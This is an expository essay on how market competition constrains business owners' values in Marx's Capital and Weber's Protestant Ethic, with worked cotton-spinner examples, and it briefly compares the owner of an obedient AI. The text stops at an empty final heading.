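# How market competition constrains what owners can value, in Marx and Weber

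## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), and Max Weber, in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), both argued that a business owner in a competitive economy has less control over how he runs his business than his ownership suggests. He may have firm views about wages, hours of work, or what money is for, but his rivals sell to the same customers and need not share those views. Economists and sociologists have long disputed how much this constrains him.

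The example here is a cotton spinner, with figures taken from Marx. In a year the spinner spends £8,000 on cotton, machinery and the like and £2,000 on wages. He sells the resulting 240,000 lb of yarn for £12,000, which leaves him £2,000 better off. A pound sterling was then 240 pence (written d.), so each lb of yarn costs him 10d. to make and sells for 12d.

Suppose (this part is not in Marx) that the spinner thinks his workers are badly paid and raises their wages by a quarter. His yarn now costs 10½d. a lb to make, and his profit drops to £1,500. He can keep this up as long as yarn sells at 12d. But his competitors in the district have kept wages where they were and put their profits into better machines, and as their costs fall they cut their prices to win customers. When the price reaches 10½d., he makes no profit. At 10¼d. he loses £250 a year, whereas on the old wages he would still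 have made £250. Shortening the working day at the same pay would have had a similar effect, since he would be paying the same wages for less yarn.

Or suppose he leaves wages and hours alone but decides that the mill is big enough, so he takes his £2,000 home every year and spends it. His yarn still costs 10d. to make, so when the price falls to 10d. he has no profit left.

Does what owners value affect what a competitive economy does? If it does, it matters who owns the mills, and a country with kinder, more pious or lazier owners would have different mills. If it does not, one could replace every owner with a better person and find the same hours and wages some years later. Marx took the second view of overwork, which he said does not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist". The same question arises with an *obedient AI*, an AI system that faithfully does what its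 owner intends. Such a system would remove one obstacle to carrying out its owner's wishes, but if his rivals owned such systems too, he would be in the same position as the spinner.

### Capital, profit, rent and competition

Wealth is *capital*, in the sense used here, when its owner advances it in order to get more wealth back. Marx explained the idea by comparing a peasant with a merchant. The peasant sells corn to buy clothes, and the money is gone once he has the clothes he wanted. The merchant buys cotton for £100 in order to sell it for £110. The coins may be the same in both cases, but they are capital only while they are used to make more money, so the merchant's £110 stops being capital if he locks it in a chest. The peasant can stop once he has what he wants, but the merchant's aim has no such limit, because he can start again with £110 just as he did with £100.

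*Profit* is what the owner has left from his sales after paying his costs, and *accumulation* means turning profit back into capital instead of consuming it. If the spinner puts his £2,000 into more cotton, machinery and workers, in the same proportions as before, he starts the next year with £12,000 and can expect a profit of £2,400 if prices hold.

Marx called the merchant's extra £10 *surplus value*. He held that it comes from labour, because workers add more value to the product than they receive in wages and the owner keeps the difference. Most economists today reject this theory of where profit comes from. This report asks whether competition dictates what owners do with their profit, which one can ask without accepting Marx's theory. The Marxist economist Giulio Palermo would object to separating the two questions, since he argues in *Competition* (2017) that studying competition without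 a critique of capital is the basic error of the mainstream schools.

In economics, *rent* is profit above what an owner needs to stay in business, and it need not involve landlords. He can spend it on his own goals without risking the firm. The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about how much an owner needs. If production methods in the cotton trade aren't changing, the spinner only has to replace worn machines and feed his family, so most of his £2,000 profit is rent. If his rivals install better machines every few years, he may need the whole £2,000 to keep up, and then he has no rent, however rich he looks to his workers. Much of the disagreement between Marx and his critics is about how much rent owners have.

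The last term, *competition*, has at least two meanings. Economists use it to describe the state of a market and, as Palermo observes, tend to define it by its opposite, market power. In their sense, a market is competitive if it has so many small sellers that none of them can set the price, or if newcomers can enter freely. Marx used the word for a pressure, which is the meaning that matters for the spinner. He wrote that free competition confronts each capitalist with the laws of capitalist production as "external coercive laws", and the *coercive laws of competition* has become the usual name for the pressure by which rivals force each owner to cut costs, expand and reinvest. Two giant firms in a ruinous race to build bigger plants may put each other under great pressure of this kind, even though they hardly fit the economists' definition.

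The pressure also depends on people being unable to escape it. A peasant who eats his own corn and sells the surplus can still feed himself when the price is bad. The spinner and the people he employs can't eat the yarn they make. Historians call their situation *market dependence*, the condition of people who can keep their livelihood only by selling goods or their own labour competitively.

Marx described the capitalist as "capital personified", and *personified capital* is his name for the owner insofar as he acts only as the growth of capital requires. Marx says that a man functions as a capitalist only insofar as getting ever more wealth is his sole motive. This is a definition, and by itself it proves nothing about actual mill owners, who also had families, religious commitments and opinions. The substantive claim is that competition makes actual owners behave like the one in the definition.

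### Constraint, displacement and reshaping

Weber described three of the ways competition can override an owner's values. He wrote that the market forces anyone involved in it to follow its rules of action. In his account, a manufacturer who breaks those rules for long will go out of business, just as a worker who cannot adapt will lose his job. He also wrote that capitalism "educates and selects the economic subjects which it needs". Forcing, selecting and educating are different processes, so they need separate terms.

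Under *constraint*, the owner keeps his values, but competition prevents him from acting on them. For example, the owner of a spinning mill might want to close at six but run the mill until half past eight because the other mills in the valley do. He may even say in public that the hours are a disgrace.

*Displacement* changes a trade as a whole. Owners whose values cost them money lose market share or fail, and others take their place, so the trade can change even if no owner changes his values. Weber's example is the Continental textile trade of the early nineteenth century, in which merchants bought cloth from peasants who wove at home. Many of these merchants, on his account, worked five or six hours a day, earned enough to live respectably, got on well with their competitors and paid a long daily visit to the tavern. Then a young man from one of the merchant families went out into the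 country, chose his weavers carefully and supervised them strictly. He called on his customers in person, charged low prices and relied on a large turnover. Merchants who would not do the same had to go out of business, which left the trade to people who worked harder.

In *reshaping*, living under competition changes what the owner wants. Weber imagined asking the driven businessmen of his day why they were never satisfied with what they had. Some might say they were providing for their children and grandchildren, but he thought it more accurate to say that business, with its continual work, had become a necessary part of their lives. Such a man is not acting against his own wishes. Weber allowed that, in an economy already capitalist, one might explain this outlook simply as adaptation to the conditions of success.

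These processes can be very hard to tell apart from outside, because each results in a mill run hard for profit. The difference would show if the pressure were removed, for example by a law that shut every mill at six. The constrained owner would be relieved, while the reshaped owner would sincerely object to the lost output. Where displacement had already happened, the owners who would have welcomed the law would have left the business. The processes can also combine in one person's life, as when a man who keeps long hours unwillingly at thirty has come to believe in them by sixty.

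### What an owner may care about

How much competition constrains an owner's values also depends on what those values concern. He may care about how his goods are produced, what he spends his profit on, or whether the business should grow at all.

An owner's values about production concern wages, hours, safety, the quality of the yarn and the age of the children who work the machines. Acting on them affects the cost of every pound of yarn he sells, and so his ability to match his rivals' prices. They put him at a disadvantage only when acting on them costs more than it saves, which is not always the case. Weber remarked that low wages are by no means the same as cheap labour. Where the work needs skill, or the machines are expensive and easily damaged, badly paid workers may cost an employer more than he saves on wages. An owner who pays well in such a trade is not at a disadvantage, and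 his rivals will probably copy him, mainly to reduce their own costs.

Competition does not dictate what an owner buys with his profit. Whether a spinner spends £500 on a carriage, a chapel or a hospital for his spinners' children, his yarn still costs 10d. a lb, so his customers and rivals have no reason to care which he chose. Marx called the division of profit between the owner's consumption and new capital the owner's "deliberate act", but competition still bears on the total he spends, since money spent on a chapel is not spent on machines. An owner may therefore find generosity easier to keep up outside his mill than inside it, because endowing a hospital does not raise his production costs, while generosity to his workers does unless it pays for itself.

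The wish not to grow is the least conspicuous of these values, and how much it endangers a business depends on the trade. A village barber can keep one chair all his life, because a barber with ten chairs does not cut hair much more cheaply. In spinning, a larger mill with newer machines makes cheaper yarn, so an owner who keeps his mill as it is falls behind. Marx thought that owners under developed capitalism are generally in the mill owner's position, and that competition compels them to keep extending their capital merely to preserve it.

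Spending and growth draw on the same £2,000, so they are easy to confuse. An owner who consumes all his profit can't grow unless he borrows. But an owner can also refuse to grow without consuming his profit. He can lend it out at interest, or earn less in the first place by closing early on Saturdays. And an owner who lives on bread and cheese and reinvests every penny may be doing exactly what he wants, in which case he would never notice that competition had any power over him.

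### Two books and three positions

Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in September 1867, and it was the only volume he lived to finish. The factory owners in it are largely English. Weber's *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* began as a two-part article of 1904–05 in the *Archiv für Sozialwissenschaft und Sozialpolitik*, a German social science journal he helped edit. He revised it for his collected essays on the sociology of religion, which began to appear in 1920, just after his death. Most English readers know it in the 1930 translation by the American sociologist Talcott Parsons.

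Weber uses *traditionalism* to mean working and trading only enough to live as one is used to living, as the cloth merchants with their tavern did. The opposing *spirit of capitalism* is the conviction that methodical money-making in one's occupation is a duty. He did not mean greed, which he thought was as old as human history. The *iron cage* is Parsons's translation of "stahlhartes Gehäuse", literally a casing as hard as steel, and it stands for the economic order that people now have to live in whether or not they share that conviction.

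Marx argues that competition compels the owners of capital to keep reinvesting, whatever they personally want. Weber argues that a religious ethic helped create an economic system that now forces the same conduct on people who no longer believe in the ethic. The reply to both is that owners keep real room for their own goals, because many of them earn rents and can spend these as they please without losing the business.

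## How competition makes owners reinvest, according to Marx

In the twelfth chapter of *Capital*, Marx imagined a trade in which a worker makes 12 articles in a twelve-hour day. Each article uses up 6 pence of materials and equipment and sells for 12 pence, so the day's sales come to 144 pence. After paying 72 pence for materials and equipment and 60 pence in wages, the owner makes 12 pence a day from each worker.

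One owner then finds a way to double a worker's daily output. His worker now makes 24 articles a day, which use up 144d. of materials, while the wage stays at 60d. Each article costs him 8½d. to make instead of 11d. He would like to keep charging 12d., but he has twice as many articles to sell, and Marx assumed that he can find the extra customers only by lowering his price. At 10d. he takes in 240d. a day and makes a profit of 36d., three times his earlier profit.

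Marx did not calculate what happens to the other owners' profits, but it follows from his figures. Their articles still cost 11d. each to make. If they match the price of 10d., they lose a penny an article, or 12d. a day per worker. If they keep charging 12d., they lose their customers. Competition, Marx wrote, "forces his competitors to adopt the new method". Once they all have, the price by Marx's account falls to 9d., and each owner again makes 12d. a day per worker. But he now has to spend 204d. a day per worker to make that profit, up from 132d.

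Suppose next that one owner in the trade thinks 60d. is too little for a day's work and pays 72d. (this example is not from Marx either). The last column of the table shows this owner's profit.

| Situation | Articles a day | Price | Sales | Materials | Profit at a 60d. wage | Profit at a 72d. wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the old method | 12 | 12d. | 144d. | 72d. | 12d. | nothing |
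| One owner alone has the new method | 24 | 10d. | 240d. | 144d. | 36d. | 24d. |
| A rival keeps the old method | 12 | 10d. | 120d. | 72d. | loss of 12d. | loss of 24d. |
| Everyone uses the new method | 24 | 9d. | 216d. | 144d. | 12d. | nothing |

Under the old method, paying wages a fifth higher than his rivals do takes all of the owner's profit. If he is the first to find the new method, he makes 24d. a day despite the higher wage, and he may well conclude that good wages and good business go together. When the others catch up, he makes nothing, although he has done nothing differently. His 24d. was a rent, and he could afford his principles only while he kept his lead. If a rival finds the method first, the owner who pays more loses money twice as fast as the others and has less time to catch up.

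The owners in the example need only ordinary motives. The first wants an extra 24d. a day, and the rest want to stop losing 12d. Marx remarked that the individual owner experiences the laws of capitalist production as "the directing motives of his operations". An owner who buys the new machine may therefore think the purchase was entirely his own idea.

### From a cheaper method to a larger business

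So far, rivals have forced an owner to change his method, but they have not forced him to reinvest. An owner with 100 workers who adopts the new method but does not want a bigger business can dismiss 50 of them, and the other 50 will still make 1,200 articles a day. His daily outlay drops from 13,200d. to 10,200d. At a price of 9d. per article, his profit is 600d. a day, half of what it used to be, but he has put no new money into the firm and has even been able to take some out.

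Marx's argument from new methods to reinvestment depends on a claim about the size of businesses. In the chapter on accumulation in *Capital*, he wrote that as capitalist production develops, owners must keep increasing the capital laid out in any given undertaking. Competition compels each owner "to keep constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it", and he can extend it only by accumulating.

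Much of the pressure to reinvest comes from the price of equipment, which the example of the 12 articles leaves out. To adopt a new method, a spinner usually has to buy a machine, and the machines grow larger and more expensive. In *Capital*, Marx used an illustration in which capital in spinning was half wages and half cotton and machinery at the start of the eighteenth century, but one-eighth wages and seven-eighths cotton and machinery in his own day. With those proportions, a spinner needs four times as much capital to employ the same number of people at the same wages. Old equipment also wears out, and an owner who has set aside only what his old machine cost may find that its modern replacement costs more. He can buy another of the old kind and sell his product at a loss, or he can make up the difference, most obviously from last year's profit.

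Marx reasoned that owners compete by selling cheaply. In his account, how cheaply they can sell depends on how much each worker produces, which depends in turn on the scale of production, so "the larger capitals beat the smaller". The minimum capital needed to run a normal business in a trade also rises over time. Owners with less than this move into trades that machinery has not yet reached, where crowding makes competition fiercer and many are ruined. Part of their capital passes to the winners and part disappears.

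An owner who does not reinvest can quickly fall behind his competitors. Marx's spinner makes £2,000 a year on a capital of £10,000. If he spends all his profit, he still has £10,000 after four years, while a neighbour who starts with the same sum and reinvests everything at the same rate of profit has £20,736. If larger mills make cheaper yarn, the first spinner is now in difficulty, even though his mill is in as good order as before. This calculation overstates the neighbour's likely gain, because the rate of profit would be unlikely to stay at 20 per cent if every spinner in Lancashire doubled his output. The difference in capital also matters only in trades where size lowers costs, which does not include a village barber's.

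Growth by reinvestment is slow, and Marx thought a second process was overtaking it. He used *concentration* for the growth of individual capitals through accumulation, and *centralisation* for the joining of existing capitals, when one owner absorbs another or several form a company. Families undo some of the concentration by dividing a business among the heirs. Centralisation can advance quickly even when a country is getting no richer, because it only moves existing wealth into fewer hands. As an example, he wrote that the world would still have no railways if it had had to wait for a few individuals to save enough to build one, whereas joint-stock companies managed it almost at once. In the third volume of *Capital* he likewise credited stock companies with undertakings too large for any individual capital.

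Credit has much the same effect. In Marx's account, it begins as a modest help to accumulation, drawing together small sums of money from all over society, and becomes "a new and terrible weapon in the battle of competition". An owner who has spent his profits can borrow the price of a new machine, but so can his competitors. Once firms grow on borrowed money, an owner who reinvests all his profits can still lose ground to a competitor who can borrow more easily. A borrower must also pay interest in good years and bad, whatever his views about wages.

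In the third volume Marx wrote that owners must improve and enlarge production "under penalty of ruin". He also argued, in *Capital Vol. III Part III*, that a falling rate of profit hastens centralisation by driving out the smaller owners. The rate falls in the example of the 12 articles, where a profit of 12d. is 9 per cent of an outlay of 132d. but only 6 per cent of 204d. Palermo notes that whether profit rates in general tend to fall is one of the most disputed questions in Marxian economics. The argument from scale does not depend on the answer, because it assumes only that larger mills have lower costs and that their owners pass some of the saving on to customers.

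If larger capitals keep beating smaller ones, each trade ends up with a few owners and eventually, at the limit Marx imagined, with one. It is unclear who would then compel that owner to reinvest. Palermo accepts that competition tends to destroy the many-sided market in which it began, but he follows Lenin in holding that the coercion continues between giant firms, each of which has to grow "in order not to die". Some giant firms do face this pressure, but others have quietly divided a market between them, and we cannot predict from an argument about the cost of yarn whether a given pair of firms will compete or divide the market.

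### The miser and the good employer

Marx thought that capitalists and misers share a passion for wealth as such, but that it has different causes. The miser's passion is "a mere idiosyncrasy", while the capitalist's is the effect of a social mechanism in which he is only one of the wheels. A miser can therefore start enjoying his money without anyone else having to change. If a mill owner who has been reinvesting all his profits does the same, his competitors will keep reinvesting, and he may soon lose his mill.

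Marx wanted readers to count this partly in the owners' favour. In the 1867 preface to *Capital*, he wrote that he dealt with individuals only as personifications of economic categories, the bearers of particular class relations and interests. He would not hold a man responsible for social relations of which he remains a product, however far he may rise above them in his own mind. On this view, an owner can hold any opinions he likes, but they will make little difference.

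In the chapter of *Capital* on the working day, a worker grants that his employer may be a model citizen, and perhaps a member of the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, but says that the thing the employer represents when they face each other has no heart in its breast. Marx then considered an objection. Overwork shortens workers' lives, and somebody has to pay to raise and train their replacements, so owners would seem to have an interest in a working day of normal length. As a class, perhaps they do. But each owner hired by the day or week, and fresh workers kept arriving from the countryside and from Ireland. An owner who shortened the day would bear the whole cost himself and share the benefit, a healthier population to hire from, with every other mill in the district. Marx compared the owners to speculators in a swindle, who all know that the crash must come and all hope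 that it will fall on a neighbour. He concluded that capital takes no account of workers' health unless society compels it to, as the Factory Acts had begun to do, and he dismissed the good or ill will of the individual capitalist as irrelevant.

Some of the employers Marx quoted seem to support him, but E. F. Sanderson's testimony is weak evidence that competition compelled owners. Sanderson, whose family firm made steel at Attercliffe, gave evidence on a proposal to stop boys under 18 from working at night. He said that it would raise his costs, though probably not by enough for manufacturers to raise the price of steel, so the firm would have to bear the difference. He admitted that, as far as the work itself went, giving up night work altogether would suit just as well. An owner who could not afford to send the boys home at night would have given the same answer as one who simply preferred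 not to. Owners who asked for such a law themselves, as a group of Staffordshire potters did, provide stronger evidence.

### What the owner may spend

Marx thought that some owners under competitive pressure to reinvest had lived austerely for a while. He drew on John Aikin, who in 1795 divided the history of Manchester's trade into four periods. In the first, manufacturers had to work hard just to make a living, and in the second they had made small fortunes but lived as plainly as before. Luxury began in the third period and increased greatly in the fourth, which covered the last thirty years of the eighteenth century. Early in that century, a manufacturer who offered his guests a pint of foreign wine could expect his neighbours to disapprove, and nobody actually engaged in business kept his own carriage until 1758.

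Marx gave an economic reason why early owners lived plainly. Average profits were low, so owners could accumulate only by extreme parsimony, and they spent less on themselves than even the interest on their capital. Later, profits were larger and the conflict between spending and accumulating eased. The owner's spending, he wrote, now "grows with his accumulation, without the one necessarily restricting the other".

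This is consistent with Marx's remark, a page or so earlier, that the more of a given profit an owner consumes, the less he can accumulate. That remark concerns one year's profit, while this one concerns a growing business. If the spinner earns a steady 20 per cent on his capital and spends a fifth of his profit, he spends £400 on himself in the first year and puts £1,600 back into the mill. His capital doubles in about five years, against about four for the neighbour who spends nothing, and by then he has over £800 a year to spend. His spending has delayed the doubling by about a year, which might matter in close competition but otherwise would not.

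Marx even held that, beyond a certain stage, some luxury becomes a business necessity. An owner who visibly lives well looks like a safe person to lend to, so his luxuries help to pay for themselves. Marx also described owners as torn between the passion for accumulation and the desire for enjoyment, and he evidently found their predicament funny. Around 1820 the economist Thomas Malthus had proposed to resolve it through a division of labour, in which manufacturers would accumulate while landlords, officials and the clergy spent. The manufacturers, who had long since come to like good living, objected loudly.

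In Marx's account, competition constrains how an owner runs his business more than it constrains his personal spending. A mill owner must keep up with other mills in machinery and scale, but if his profits are large enough, he can do so and still dine well. He could also fund a school instead of buying wine, though Marx would probably have answered that owners seldom did.

### Enforcer and source

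Marx denied that competition is the cause of nearly everything owners do. In the *Grundrisse*, his economic notebooks of 1857–58, he wrote that competition is conceptually nothing but "the inner nature of capital", which appears to each owner as a necessity from outside because many capitals act on one another. A later notebook of the *Grundrisse* describes competition as the way capitals force capital's own requirement, growth, on one another and on themselves. In the same notebook, Marx agrees on this point with the clergyman Thomas Chalmers, whose book he otherwise thought ridiculous. Chalmers had observed that a businessman with a fortune of £20,000 this year wants £24,000 next year, whatever the money will buy by then.

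In *Capital*, Marx wrote that one has to understand capital before one can understand what competing owners do. He compared this to astronomy, where the apparent motions of the planets make sense only to someone who knows their real motions.

Palermo calls competition the enforcer of capital's laws, and his clearest example is profit. Owners move their money from trades with low profits to trades with high ones, which tends to bring the rates closer together. This explains why a brewer and a spinner earn about the same return, but not why there is a return to share, or why it is 10 per cent rather than 1,000. To explain that, Palermo turns to the class relation between owners and workers. A worker who owns no workshop or land can leave any particular employer but must then find another, so owners as a group can obtain labour on terms that leave them a profit.

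An owner with no rivals would be free of the drive to accumulate if competition is its source. He might still be subject to it if competition only enforces a drive that belongs to capital, but it is hard to see how. If he stopped wanting more, he would merely stop treating his wealth as capital, which by itself would do him no harm. Marx's remark about the miser also suggests this. If a social mechanism produces the capitalist's passion for wealth, then an owner who is no longer subject to that mechanism but still accumulates does so out of habit or because he likes it.

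The claim is more useful when read historically. Rivals can force one another to reinvest only where people depend on the market, which they have not always done. The *Grundrisse* makes a similar point about the guilds, the associations that regulated a town's crafts. Marx wrote that in the guilds' heyday, their rules gave guild industry all the freedom it required, and that the rules became an obstacle only when capital had grown strong enough to require something else.

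In the chapter on the working day, Marx argued that when people produce mainly for use, their wants set some limit to the labour a master extracts, but that production for sale has no such limit. He claimed that slavery in the American South kept something of a patriarchal character while plantations produced chiefly for local needs. Once they exported cotton, working enslaved people to death, sometimes within seven years, became part of the owners' calculations. This account understates the cruelty of the earlier plantations. Even if one accepts it, the example cannot separate production for profit, as the source of the drive to extract more labour, from the pressure of the world market, which enforces it, because both reached the cotton states together.

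### Elster's objection

In *Making Sense of Marx* (1985), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster objected that Marx often explained what people do by its function. Such an explanation holds that owners act in a certain way because it is good for capital, without showing how the benefit causes the action. Biologists may explain the heart by what it does for the body because, through natural selection, animals with worse hearts left fewer descendants. Elster wanted a comparable connection in society, and he thought that Marx often offered none.

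Some of Marx's sentences about the capitalist as personified capital can seem to explain reinvestment by its historical result. He wrote that the capitalist forces humanity to produce for production's sake, which creates the material conditions for a higher form of society, and that the capitalist is historically justified only in this role. Even if that is a fair judgment of the nineteenth century, mill owners did not buy spinning machines in order to create those conditions.

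A defender of Marx can reply that competition connects what capital "needs" to what individual owners do. In the example of the 12 articles, the first owner adopts the new method to gain 24d. a day. His rivals then lose money until they either copy him or close and stop being owners. After some years nearly every owner in the trade is using the method that capital "needs", and each of them adopted it for an ordinary motive.

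The reply works for Marx's explanations of conduct that affects an owner's own costs, and so his survival, but not for conduct that would benefit owners as a class and harm whichever owner undertook it. For example, owners as a class would benefit from sparing their workers' health, but Marx insists in the chapter on the working day that competition pushes each owner to do the opposite.

If shirts and bread become cheaper, wages can fall without workers living any worse. On Marx's figures, a fall in the daily wage from 60d. to 36d. raises every owner's profit from 12d. to 36d. But Marx wrote that an owner who makes shirts more cheaply need not be trying to lower wages, and has the same motive to cut his costs whether or not workers buy what he makes. The fall in wages is a by-product, so it doesn't explain why he cut his costs.

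The reply also works only if owners who refuse to adapt fail before the methods or the market change again. Formal models of selection define this condition exactly, and it is not always met.

### Without the labour theory of value

Marx gave his example of the 12 articles in hours of labour as well as in pence, but most of the argument holds with the pence alone, without the theory that connects the two. If one owner makes an article for 8½d. and another for 11d., then at any price in between, the first makes money and the second loses it, wherever profit ultimately comes from.

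Two steps in Marx's argument need correcting. The first is the price cut. Suppose only the owner with 100 workers has the new method. If he keeps them all and sells 2,400 articles at 10d. each, he makes a profit of 3,600d. a day. If he dismisses half of them and sells 1,200 articles at the old price of 12d., he makes 4,200d., and his rivals lose no sales to him. He gains by expanding only if he can sell the larger output for more than 10¼d. an article. Pressure on the other owners is therefore more likely once several have the method, since any of them can then take customers from the rest by charging a little less. If a patent or a well-kept secret stops the method from spreading, that pressure may never arise.

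The second is the price at which the trade settles. Marx arrived at 9d. by counting the labour in each article. An economist who rejects his theory would say instead that owners keep expanding and newcomers keep entering until the trade is no more profitable than others. If the ordinary return is the 9 per cent that owners earned at the start, the price stops falling at about 9¼d. An owner who pays the usual wage then makes 18d. a day from each worker, and the owner who pays 72d. makes 6d.

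So the owner who pays higher wages stays in business. He is even better off than under the old method, when the higher wage left him no profit, because wages are now a smaller part of his costs. But his rivals make three times as much profit from each worker, so they will have three times as much to spend on the next machine.

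## Why competition alone could not have started capitalism, according to Weber

Weber accepted much of what Marx had said about the pressure on owners. In the second chapter of *The Protestant Ethic*, he described the modern economy as "an immense cosmos" that people enter at birth and, at least as individuals, must take as they find it. He also thought that capitalism no longer needed support from religion and could continue even if manufacturers and workers accepted no ethic of hard work. But he described the penalty for not adapting a little more cautiously than Marx. He wrote that an owner who does not adapt "must go under, or at least cannot rise", which means that some such owners may stay in business.

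Weber objected to using competitive pressure to explain how capitalism began. Competition can spread a way of working only once somebody already works that way. If twenty spinners in a valley all ran their mills for six hours a day and spent what they earned (the example is not Weber's), their yarn would cost about the same and none of them could undercut the rest. They could keep competing like this for generations. A spinner who worked twelve hours and reinvested his profits would soon upset the arrangement, but competition among the twenty would not explain how he came to work that way. Weber added that such a way of life had to begin among whole groups of people and "not in isolated individuals alone".

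Weber thought greed was the wrong motive to explain the first spinner, however common it is. In Marx's example of the 12 articles, by contrast, the owner who finds the new method adopts it simply because he wants more money. Weber claimed that a Neapolitan cab driver is greedier and less scrupulous than an Englishman in the same position, but his only evidence was that anyone could find this out for himself. His historical argument is better. In every age greedy men have lent to princes, collected taxes for a share and financed wars, and they could make a fortune this way without changing how anybody wove cloth.

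Weber contrasted two attitudes to making money. When a retired associate urged the Augsburg banker Jakob Fugger to give others a chance, Fugger replied that he wanted to make money as long as he could. Weber saw this as a personal inclination, not a moral principle. Benjamin Franklin, the American printer and statesman, told young tradesmen that anyone who idles away five shillings' worth of time might as well throw five shillings into the sea, and he treated such waste as a failure of duty. The difference would hardly have mattered to Fugger's competitors, since a rival who works constantly for love of money is as hard to keep up with as one who does so from duty. But few people have Fugger's temperament, and a community can teach all its members a sense of duty like the one Franklin described.

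Weber argued that the spirit of capitalism came before the capitalist economy in Massachusetts, where Franklin was born. People complained of New Englanders' calculating pursuit of profit as early as 1632. Preachers, graduates, craftsmen and small farmers had founded the New England colonies for religious reasons, yet capitalism developed far less in some of the colonies that became Southern states, which large capitalists had founded as businesses. This comparison is weaker than Weber thought. The New Englanders came from a country where many people already lived by trade, and they may have brought its habits with them. Southern planters also calculated their profits closely. Weber could call their economy less capitalist because he counted only businesses that employed free labour as modern capitalism.

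### The cloth merchants and the newcomer

Weber's tavern-going cloth merchants hardly had to look for business until the young man upset their trade. Peasants brought their cloth to town, where somebody, often an official, appraised it, and the merchants paid the customary price. Middlemen from distant markets visited or wrote to the merchants, asking for the qualities they had always bought. The merchants used capital and kept proper books, so Weber considered their firms capitalist in form.

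The young man supervised the weavers strictly, turning them "from peasants into laborers". He sold directly to final customers as far as he could and adapted the cloth to what they wanted. In the price war that followed, the successful merchants made fortunes and reinvested them in the business instead of lending them at interest. Those who wanted to keep living in the old way had to spend less on themselves.

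The newcomer often had no factory and no new machinery. In several cases that Weber knew of, the upheaval began with a few thousand in capital borrowed from relatives, so he concluded that lack of money had not held the trade back. He thought the newcomer's character mattered much more. The first man to do business in the new way met mistrust, moral indignation and sometimes invented stories about his past, and he also had to win the confidence of his customers and weavers. This may be one reason Weber looked for the origin of the new conduct in groups, since a man whose town thinks him disgraceful will find it easier to persist if his congregation believes he is doing his duty.

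In this example, one owner's values changed an entire trade because his appetite for work made cloth cheaper, and his competitors then had to work his hours even if they did not share his appetite. Competition spreads values that lower costs, no matter who holds them first, so if he had felt as strongly about doubling his weavers' pay, he would probably have changed only his own firm, and not for long.

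The example is weaker as evidence that the new spirit came before any economic change. Weber asked readers to imagine a typical merchant's routine and named no firm or town. He also did not explain why the trade stayed leisurely for so long and then changed suddenly. By then English mills were selling machine-made yarn and cloth on the Continent, and railways were starting to make distant customers easier to reach. A historian who prefers economic causes could argue that the opportunities had changed and that someone in the trade was bound to act on them sooner or later.

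### Traditionalism

Weber's best-known example of traditionalism is a farm labourer who mows 2½ acres a day at 1 mark an acre, earning 2½ marks. The farmer wants the harvest in before the weather turns, so he raises the rate to 1¼ marks. The labourer could now easily mow 3 acres and earn 3¾ marks. Instead he mows only 2 acres, which earns him his usual 2½ marks. He works only as much as he must to earn what he is used to, and the higher rate means he can do that with less work.

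By the same reasoning, an employer who wants more work should pay less. At about 83 pfennigs an acre, the labourer would have to mow 3 acres to earn his 2½ marks. Employers had believed in this method for centuries, and Weber quoted the Dutch writer Pieter de la Court, who said that people work only because, and as long as, they are poor. Weber thought the method worked only up to a point, because underfed labourers mow slowly. For skilled or careful work, an employer also needs people who, at least during working hours, stop calculating how to get their usual wage for the least effort. Weber held that neither high nor low wages could produce this attitude, which required a long education.

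Weber found a clue in what employers said about their young unmarried women workers. Employers complained that most of these women clung to the methods they had first learned and that better piece rates made no difference. The exceptions were women with a religious upbringing, especially those from Pietist homes (Pietism was a movement for stricter devotion within German Protestantism). These women concentrated, saved and felt an obligation to the job. Weber said that statistics confirmed this. He also thought that eighteenth-century English workers smashed their Methodist colleagues' tools mainly because the Methodists worked so willingly.

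Employers are biased judges of their workers' characters, and the labourer with the scythe was in an unusually strong position. His 2½ marks covered his needs, and the farmer could not easily replace him in the middle of the harvest. If other men had been waiting for work, the farmer might have hired one who would mow 3 acres. Workers can keep to traditionalism more easily when they are unlikely to lose their jobs.

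### From the calling to saving

Weber traced the new attitude to a sequence of religious ideas, beginning with the *calling*, the belief that God has set each person a task in ordinary life. Martin Luther used it to deny that monks led holier lives than cobblers. But Luther's version was fairly conservative, because it held that a cobbler should be content to remain one.

John Calvin's followers added *predestination*, the doctrine that God has decided from eternity whom he will save and that nothing a person does can change his decision. Priests and sacraments cannot help. Believers wanted to know whether God had chosen them. In Weber's account, their pastors told them that they had a duty to believe they were chosen and that hard work in their calling was the best way to overcome doubt. Work could not earn salvation, but a disciplined life could be a sign of it. Since a lapse might be a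 sign of damnation, the discipline had to cover the whole of life. Calvinists did not have the relief of confession, which let Catholics who had lapsed start again.

The last element was *asceticism*, the refusal of pleasure for religious reasons. Monks had practised it in monasteries, and the Puritans, who were mostly strict English Calvinists, practised it in business. They condemned idleness and display but not profit. If God showed a man a lawful way to earn more, he ought to take it. He could not spend much of the money on himself, however, and living off it in idleness was a sin, so the obvious choice was to reinvest it. Weber called the result an ascetic compulsion to save. A Puritan spinner with £2,000 a year would therefore have reinvested most of it even without competitors, whereas Marx's spinner reinvests because of competition.

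The link between predestination and hard work is psychological, and a reader may doubt it, since a man who cannot affect his fate has no obvious reason to discipline himself. Weber's case also rests largely on what ministers wrote, which may not reflect what shopkeepers did. The English historian R. H. Tawney, in his foreword to the 1930 translation of Weber, noted that most of the illustrations come from English Puritans of the later seventeenth century. He suggested that Calvinism and the capitalist spirit might both be effects of earlier economic changes, and he found plenty of that spirit in fourteenth-century Venice and Florence.

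Weber compared Florence with the backwoods of eighteenth-century Pennsylvania. Florence was the money market of Europe, yet its moralists at best tolerated the pursuit of profit for its own sake. Rich men left large sums to the Church as conscience money and sometimes even gave money back to former debtors. In Pennsylvania, where trade was always close to falling back into barter for lack of coin, the same pursuit was a moral duty. Weber thought it absurd to explain Pennsylvania's ethic as a reflection of its economy. But Florence also creates a difficulty for him, because its bankers and cloth merchants built large businesses without that ethic. To keep his thesis, he had to treat their capitalism as a different kind from the modern one, so his argument depends partly on how he defines modern capitalism.

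### The tenants who had to compete

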